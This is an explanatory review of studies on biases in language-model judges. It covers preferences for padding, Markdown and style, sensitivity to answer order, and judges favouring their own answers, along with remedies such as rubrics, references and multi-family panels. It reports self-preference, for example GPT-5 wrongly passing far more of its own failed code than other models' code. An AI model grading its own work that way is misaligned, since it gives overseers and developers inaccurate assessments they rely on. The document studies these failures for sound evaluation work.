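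In early tests from 2023, Zheng and colleagues took MT-Bench answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list, with no new information. GPT-4 preferred the padded version for 2 of 23 answers (8.7%), while two other judges each preferred it for 21 (91.3%). When the researchers reversed the order of two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, though these pairs were hard to judge because the same model had written both answers.

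### Padding and formatting in newer judges

Sadman Kabir Soumik ran similar tests on models from 2024 and 2025. His 2026 paper is also called *Judging the Judges*, like the 2024 work on judges and strict teachers, but the two are unrelated. Five judges compared pairs built to isolate one feature each:

- **Padding:** 50 pairs, each with a short answer (64 words on average) and a longer version (178 words) meant to add elaboration but no facts.
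- **Truncation:** 25 pairs, each with a full answer (485 words) and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Here the longer answer really is better.
- **Formatting:** 50 pairs with the same content in Markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose, shown in both orders.
- **Position:** 50 pairs of identical answers.

All five judges recognised the complete answer in at least 88% of the truncation pairs. They differed widely on the padding pairs, as the table shows. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer or the formatted answer.

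| Judge | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, critique first | Longer answer, critique and rubric | Markdown, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

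With the plain prompt, three judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. The test is imperfect because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was apparently shorter than the original.

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama. Whether a preference for formatting is a bias depends on what readers want, so Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 73–97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are a small sample, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but even if the human rate were 70%, both Gemini models and Claude would be well above it.

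The preference for Markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose it in every mathematics pair, but their preference scores in creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. Lists and headings may make a technical answer easier to follow, so part of the preference could be reasonable.

### What a critique does to these biases

The plain prompt already asked for a verdict with some reasoning. The critique prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, and it had opposite effects on formatting and length.

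The more elaborate prompt reduced the preference for Markdown from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But it did not reduce the preference for length. Four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer, and the fifth stayed the same. Llama's change of 0.02 amounts to one pair and is negligible, but GPT-4o's rise of 0.30 is equivalent to 15 of the 50 pairs changing from a tie to a win for the longer answer. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt leads the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. A judge that has to write about strengths also finds more to praise in a padded answer.

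Soumik ran a combined prompt in both orders, asking for the critique and scores on five general criteria. Most of the improvement on formatting disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and Claude 0.73, though Llama's score fell from 0.40 to 0.35.

With the combined prompt, Claude became more partial to long and formatted answers, but its agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench pairs also rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on that benchmark. Better agreement with people is therefore not evidence that a bias has shrunk.

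The human votes may reflect the same surface features. Chen and colleagues found that predictors that saw only the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, and 55–67% of the labels across five public datasets. Good answers are often longer and better laid out, so this doesn't prove that the voters were biased. But a judge that relied heavily on surface form could match many of their votes.

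### Why longer answers can score higher without a bias

Correlating length with score is easier than editing answers, but the result is hard to interpret. In Lin's experiment with Taiwanese examinations, longer answers to the same question scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for the six judges. This looks like a strong length bias, but the correlations alone can't confirm it.

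A comparison of two writers suggests that the judges were not rewarding length. Claude Sonnet 5's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT-5.6 Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. At high reasoning effort, Luna outscored Sonnet by 0.055 with less than half as many characters. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers hardly changed in length.

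Lin's explanation is that an answer that covers more of the criteria is usually both longer and better. In the example about the seasons, adding a sentence saying that one hemisphere has winter while the other has summer would make the answer longer and earn two more points. Saying the same thing in twice as many words would still earn only two. Longer answers to the same question would therefore tend to score higher, even if the judge gives no credit for length.

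This comparison makes a large bonus for length unlikely only if the two models' answers were about equally good, and no person marked the answers to check that. If Sonnet's answers deserved 0.80 and the judges added 0.07 for length, the averages would look much the same.

Average length also depends mostly on the questions with the longest answers, probably the essays. The judges gave all six writers nearly equal scores on those questions, so the averages may reveal little about the shorter ones. Lin didn't repeat the length analysis without the rubric, so the experiment can't show that the rubric removed a bias.

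Norman and colleagues found that length had an effect of less than 0.011 on their 21 judges, but they used a single pairwise rubric throughout, so the small effect could be due to the rubric, the judges or the test.

Comparing the judge's correlation with the correlation for human scorers is an improvement, but it can also mislead. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) used three large sets of student essays that people had scored.

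| Essays | What graders scored | Length and human score | Length and Llama 3.1 70B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | Overall quality | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude from the top row that the judge was less sensitive to length than people were. But if a judge disagrees with people, its scores will tend to correlate less with whatever people's scores correlate with, including length, and random scores would show no correlation.

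Their published figures imply a correlation of about 0.61 between Llama's scores and people's on ASAP 2.0. People's scores correlate with length at 0.71, so if Llama's scores were related to length only through what they share with people's, their expected correlation with length would be 0.61 × 0.71, or 0.43. The actual figure is close, at 0.47. On the other two sets, Llama's scores agree less with people's but follow length at least as closely as people's do. Those results suggest a preference for length more than the researchers' conclusion does, but this remains uncertain without tests on edited essays.

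### A rubric and an order to ignore style

A prompt can also tell the judge what to ignore. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, combined such an instruction with a rubric. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways meant to preserve its content: with grammar mistakes, in slang, and with phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language.

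Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B graded all the versions from 1 to 10. Their rubric described the score levels, from completely wrong to perfectly correct and complete. The prompt also forbade them to take off points for grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style or informal language. The essays lost points anyway:

| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
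| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 was, a loss of 0.40 points when Qwen graded mathematics with non-native phrasing.

A judge can check that 2x = 8 gives x = 4 however casually a student explains it. An argumentative essay has no single answer to check, so the standard "correct and complete" leaves more room for the judge's general impression of quality to affect the grade. Rewriting an essay in slang may also make its argument less precise, which would justify some of the lost marks.

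The rubric and the order together were not enough for essays, but the experiment can't show how much they helped, because every grading prompt included both. The rubric was also general. Criteria written for each essay, such as whether it answers a particular objection, might leave less room for style, but Jadhav and colleagues didn't test that.

Kucia and colleagues compared a prompt that gave the judge only the trait names and the scale with one that fully described each score. For the single overall score on ASAP 2.0, the full descriptions brought Llama 3.1 70B closer to human scores. Its quadratic weighted kappa with them rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and its average score went from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below.

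On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the full text lowered average agreement from 0.32 to 0.24 and left the judge much too harsh on language. The table shows how far its average scores fell below people's on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Trait | Names only | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.74 | 1.07 |
| Grammar | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Conventions, such as punctuation | 1.05 | 1.03 |

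Grammar is a proper criterion here, so harshness about it is a surface bias only when it affects scores for something else, as may have happened with the informal essays. Kucia and colleagues also note that they never told the judge who had written the essays, while human raters often adjust their expectations for learners. A description of a perfect score gives the judge no reason to make that adjustment.

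A few human marks may help more than a longer rubric in such a case. Across the models, traits and prompts tested on ELLIPSE, a median of five essays was enough to detect a consistent gap between human and judge scores, and five was the smallest sample the researchers tried. An evaluator can then add the average gap to the judge's scores. This corrects their overall level but doesn't change the ranking of the essays, so a fluent essay with weak ideas would still score higher than a clumsy one with good ideas.

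### When the overall verdict departs from the criteria

Even a judge that scores each criterion fairly can give style too much weight in its overall verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied this on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares each model's answers with a baseline model's. They asked the judge to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall preference, but did not tell it how to weigh the criteria.

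For a panel of four judges, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores across the models. The average correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

A model that writes well may also be more accurate, so a correlation can't show that style determined the verdict. The researchers therefore altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

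| Change to every answer | Loss of overall score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording with few synonyms | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

These changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and the factual change affects only one statement, which the judge may not have recognised as false without a reference. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, although the instructions were to keep every factual claim. Still, few users would want a rude but correct answer to lose seven times as much as a polite one with an important error.

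Such a judge can change which model looks better. Feuer and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B trained on different datasets, including Tulu and Magpie. They tested each version before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model further on people's or models' preferences between answers. The first three columns show results on tests with known answers, and the last shows the judge's results.

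| Training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

The Tulu version scores higher on all three tests, both before and after DPO, but the judge scores the Magpie version far higher. DPO more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score while its world knowledge fell. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores would choose Magpie and might not notice the loss. Magpie's answers may be clearer or more pleasant to read, which tests with known answers don't measure. But the results show that a large gain on Arena-Hard need not mean a more knowledgeable model.

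A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined single verdicts on the same benchmark. They fitted a formula that predicts a judge's overall verdict from its own five criterion scores:

overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + remainder

Another version included squares and products of the scores. The criteria left 26% of the variance in the overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ 32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1 32B. With reasoning turned off, the unexplained share rose to about 60% for QwQ 32B and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1 32B.

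The judge's failure to follow instructions explains only part of this. The judge was told to consider how much each criterion should count for the subject at hand, so it could rightly give more weight to correctness in a physics question and to style in a poem. A formula that uses the same weights for all 500 questions leaves such differences unexplained. The program also recorded "no preference" when it failed to find a verdict in the judge's output, which adds noise.

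The 2025 results also make the most striking figure from 2024 less convincing. The judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges hardly distinguished between the criteria. If style and correctness scores rise and fall together, both will correlate closely with the overall score, whichever one the judge relies on. The experiment with altered answers is therefore better evidence that style outweighs correctness.

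Averaging also hides the problem. The same five criteria explained single verdicts poorly, but they explained nearly all the variation between models once Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into the benchmark's ranking scores.

One way to stop a judge from reweighting its criteria is to have it decide only whether each criterion is met and let a program add up fixed points, as HealthBench does. This doesn't help if the judge's general impression of an answer influences its decision on every criterion, as the correlations above 0.93 suggest. That impression probably has less influence on a narrow criterion such as "names the tilt of the axis" than on a score from 1 to 5 for correctness.

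Soumik used a broader rubric, in which judges scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gave a separate verdict. Without a critique, the rubric changed the judges' agreement with people on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes were statistically significant. Soumik's text gives no bias scores for the rubric alone. It might reduce bias or increase it, since scoring completeness and depth could favour longer answers.

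### What a reference can and cannot correct

A reference should help most against a polished answer that is wrong, because the answer still contradicts the reference however well it reads. Shi and colleagues found a gain of about seven points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which fits this. But in those pairs the worse answer differs in substance as well as polish, so the gain doesn't show whether judges with a reference would ignore padding or Markdown when the content is the same.

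None of the studies discussed here settles whether these aids stop judges rewarding length, style and position. To settle it, a study would need to have a judge grade the same edited pairs with and without a reference. Soumik ran a prompt with a reference but reports no bias scores for it in the text. Lin removed the criteria and official answers but did not repeat the length analysis.

A long reference full of headings might also bias a judge towards answers that look like it, especially with a prompt such as Shi and colleagues' RefMatch, which tells the judge to pick the answer closer to the reference in style as well as meaning. Evaluators who use such a prompt could reduce the risk by writing references in plain prose.

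### Position, and other kinds of order

Soumik's five judges showed almost no position bias on identical answers, with scores of at most 0.04. This is an easy test because a judge can detect that the texts are the same and call a tie. On the 400 real MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed.

| Judge | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Fewer wins for first answer | Fewer wins for second answer |
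|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 54 | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 51 | 28 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 83 | 48 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 67 | 30 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 | 131 | 22 | 11 |

Ties rose by 33 to 69 pairs, so answer order or chance variation between runs changed the verdict on roughly one pair in ten or more. Chance should reduce wins for both answers about equally, but wins for the first answer fell more with all five judges, most clearly the two Gemini models. This suggests a mild preference for the first answer when the choice is close.

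Norman and colleagues found a stronger position bias, above 0.10, in two judges in commercial use, although both gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a test.

The critique and rubric did not make verdicts less dependent on order. Soumik says they did, because the combined prompt cut Claude's ties from 131 to 50 when it judged answers in both orders. But a critique cut its ties from 98 to 14 even when it saw only one order, which can explain the drop. For the other four judges, ties over both orders stayed the same or rose.

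Swapping the order of the answers can reveal position bias, but when the two verdicts disagree, the evaluator still doesn't know which is right. On 200 LLMBar pairs, where one answer is always better, counting disagreements as ties lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points. An evaluator who needs a winner could collect more verdicts on the tied pairs or send those pairs to a person.

Single-answer grading avoids any effect from the order of answers, but the judge still reads the criteria and score levels in some order. If it scores several criteria in one reply, each score can influence the next. The 2025 study by Feuer's team found that scoring the criteria one at a time instead of together changed the raw scores considerably but not the ranking of the models. HealthBench prevents this influence by using a separate call for each criterion, which costs more.

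Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Neither experiment reversed the order of the criteria or the score levels while keeping everything else the same. Evaluators can check whether order affects grades under their own rubric by reversing the criteria or the score levels and regrading a sample of answers.

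## Do these aids stop judges favouring their own answers?

Rubrics have not stopped judges favouring their own answers. The bias appeared even when a program could check every criterion, and in a medical study it was about as strong with a rubric as without one. One study with official answers found no such preference, but it could easily have missed a small one.

### Why self-preference is hard to measure

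A judge may be right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate deserved from undeserved preferences. They looked at pairs of mathematics solutions in which only one was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own solution, that solution was correct 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

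Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise a correct solution, regardless of who wrote the wrong one. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being the better answer, and gave other models' wrong answers a 43% chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, both figures were about 35%. Across all their tests, accounting for this effect removed 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

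The same control weakens the evidence that critiques reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges showed less undeserved self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models seemed to favour their own answers more.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear criteria stop judges favouring their own answers. They used two benchmarks where a program can check which criteria an answer fails. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and each hidden test served as one criterion. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged all the answers, including their own, one criterion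 at a time.

The measure covers only criteria that an answer really fails:

self-preference ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own answers / average share wrongly passed in answers from other model families

A lenient judge gets a ratio of 1 if it is equally lenient with its own answers and other models' answers. GPT-5's code failed 337 LiveCodeBench tests, and GPT-5 as judge wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. For code from other families, it wrongly passed 1.9% on average, so its ratio is 20.

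| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

On LiveCodeBench, six of the 12 judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as passed when the answer was their own. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 were more likely to do this, but the difference was significant for only two. GPT-5 was 47% more likely to do so on IFEval, but that figure is based on seven wrong passes.

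The ratio of 20 overstates GPT-5's favouritism, because strong models tend to make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with three models of similar ability, one at a time, using only the tests that both models' code had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12. Some of the remaining gap may arise because GPT-5 misreads a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it judges it.

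An older explanation, proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), is that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation, since the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 among the most predictable answers. Whether judges recognised their own answers seemed to matter more. When nine of the judges were asked which answers were their own, the ratio was 1.88 for their own code that they recognised and 0.72 for their own code that they didn't.

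Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference on IFEval than grading each criterion, even though the judge saw the same criteria. But asking for one overall score produced about as little as grading each criterion, so splitting up the verdict doesn't explain the difference. More reasoning didn't clearly reduce self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on IFEval was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide margins of error.

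### What self-preference does to a ranking

No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models from different families as the standard. By that standard, six of the 12 judges favoured their own answers, four were harder on them, and two showed no clear preference. The bias remained even though the judges applied criteria written by physicians and wrote a critique explaining each verdict before giving it.

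With each judge's general leniency subtracted, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. The next table uses invented scores to show the effect of a 4.6-point bonus when three models are close.

| Model | Score without the bonus | Score when model C is the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 63 |
| B | 61 | 61 |
| C | 59 | 63.6 |

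Model C moves from last to first, although none of the answers has changed. In the actual data, GPT-5 led by eight points and would have come first even without its bonus. Gemma 3 4B's bonus alone would have lifted it from tenth of the 12 models to a tie for fourth.

The majority vote can be wrong, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the other models. But the panel included a model from each judge's family, which can hide self-preference. When the researchers removed the judge's own family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

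Self-preference was stronger in conversations about communication and emergency referrals, and slightly stronger for criteria that describe a fault. Physicians also disagreed more than usual about emergency referrals, so judges may favour their own answers more when the right verdict is less clear.

### The same medical answer, ranked by different judges

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used a measure that doesn't require a correct verdict. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked at work. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, anonymised and in random order. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight answers.

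The main measure of bias is the average rank an answer gets from the seven outside judges, minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. If the outside judges place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is +2. Since every judge ranks the same answer, how well a model writes does not in itself raise or lower its bias score.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table shows four of the eight, with two other measures.

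| Judge | Places higher than outside judges | Points above outside judges' scores | Own answer beats a competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The figures in the last column mostly reflect the quality of the answers, because outside judges also put Claude Opus 5 first and Qwen3.8 27B last. They don't show that Opus is the most biased judge or that Qwen underrates its own answers. The scores can mislead too, because a judge that marks all answers harshly will also mark its own harshly. Terra gave its own answers lower scores than outside judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

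Ansari and colleagues then removed the five criteria and asked the judges to rank answers on overall quality alone, using a random sample of 100 of the questions. The average bias was 1.26 places, practically the same as with the rubric. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured themselves. The exception was Qwen3.8 27B, which had also shown the weakest bias with the rubric.

Ansari and colleagues conclude from this and Pombal's results that rubric design is not an effective tool against self-preference. Their own test supports a narrower conclusion, because the five criteria were general and judges could rank the answers in a different order from their scores, so the rubric never constrained the ranking. Pombal and colleagues showed that self-preference can survive narrow criteria written for one prompt, but they didn't test whether it got worse without them. Such criteria may therefore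 reduce self-preference, but an evaluator can't rely on them to eliminate it.

No physicians ranked the answers, so the study can't show whether a model judging its own answers was more or less accurate than the outside judges. A model that rates a certain treatment as best will recommend it and then give higher scores to answers that recommend it. This raises the scores of its own answers, just as favouring its own style would, and a rubric whose only criterion is "accuracy" doesn't correct for either.

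### Hiding or revealing the author

The judges in the main test favoured their own answers even though they didn't see any names, so hiding authorship doesn't prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues regraded 200 questions with every answer labelled by model, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places.

Labels mattered more in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored each other's selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria. The models wrote no text, so they could not favour their own style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

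The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Scores were about 0.4 points higher with the "your own selection" label, regardless of the selection's actual source. Ansari's team used model names instead, and a judge may not connect a name such as "GPT-5.6 Terra" with itself. The tasks also differed, so the wording of the label may not be the only reason the results differed.

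Hiding authorship is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and removes the effect of labels. But it doesn't remove a judge's preference for features of the text itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with those of three outside models and found that both answer style and the data used in a judge's later training influence self-preference.

### An examination study that found no family preference

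Lin, whose judges graded Taiwanese examination answers with official answers and criteria, found no sign that judges favoured their own model family. These are the average scores, where 1 means full marks:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Luna scored its own answers 0.013 higher than Sonnet did, and Sonnet scored its own 0.022 lower than Luna did. Averaging these two gaps cancels any difference in the judges' strictness and gives −0.005, which is effectively zero. At least four features of the study could explain this result.

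Official answers may reduce self-preference because a judge that can see the right answer has less need to rely on its own mistaken one. This explanation is plausible but untested. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) also found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers, and credits the references, but it had no comparison without them. Lin regraded some answers without the official ones but doesn't report whether a family preference appeared.

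The reference answer would have to come from a source other than the judge. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer will tend to mark that answer as correct and, as *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found, penalise correct ones.

Lin's judges had to choose from defined marking levels, and six of the 24 questions had only two. Having so few levels could hide a preference too slight to move an answer up a level. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because other questions had up to 26 levels, and Pombal's judges showed self-preference with only "met" and "not met" to choose from.

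**Few questions and high scores.** The answers averaged about 0.87, which left little room to overrate them. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly restores 10% of the marks that other models' answers should lose, and 15% for its own. That 50% difference would give its own answers an extra 0.13 × 0.05, or only 0.0065, on average. Lin's 24 questions are far too few to detect this. A bonus as large as GPT-5's on HealthBench would have been easier to detect.

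Lin tested only two models, one per family, and notes that this is too few to rule out self-preference, which varies greatly between judges. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two, was also a judge in the medical study, where it ranked its own answers 0.65 places higher than outside judges did but scored them 0.09 points lower. Lin looked only at scores, so a ranking might have revealed a preference that the scores did not. The other model, Luna, was not in the medical study, but the two related GPT-5.6 models had the strongest bias there.

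Lin could have missed a modest preference because scores were high and there were few questions. The null result is therefore compatible with Pombal's findings and doesn't show that official answers remove the bias.

### Panels and other remedies

The best-supported remedy is to use judges from several families. If one of five judges gives its own model 4.6 points too many, averaging the five scores cuts the bonus to about 0.9. If every competing model has a judge on the panel, the bonuses only partly cancel, because some judges favour their own models much more than others do. An evaluator can also leave out each judge's scores for its own family, but then different judges grade different models, so the evaluator has to correct for differences in strictness.

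Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code. On IFEval, no change was statistically significant. A majority needs at least two votes besides GPT-5's own, so much of the remaining 4.2 probably comes from other judges missing the same subtle faults.

Shared mistakes also limit what a panel can do for accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

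effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.5 effective votes for a panel of ten and finds that mixing model families doesn't eliminate shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of several judges' grades did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven test sets. A panel is therefore more useful for reducing the effect of one judge's favouritism than for finding the right verdict.

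Another option is to reserve one model family for judging and never test it, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests. This prevents direct self-preference, but the judge may still favour models trained on similar data.

A program should replace the judge on any criterion it can check, since a program has no answers of its own to favour. For other criteria, single-answer grading seems safer than pairwise comparison, and a correct reference from an outside source may help. Pombal and colleagues also reduced self-preference on IFEval by dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed. In medicine, this approach could remove important criteria along with unclear ones, so having experts review the criteria first would be safer.
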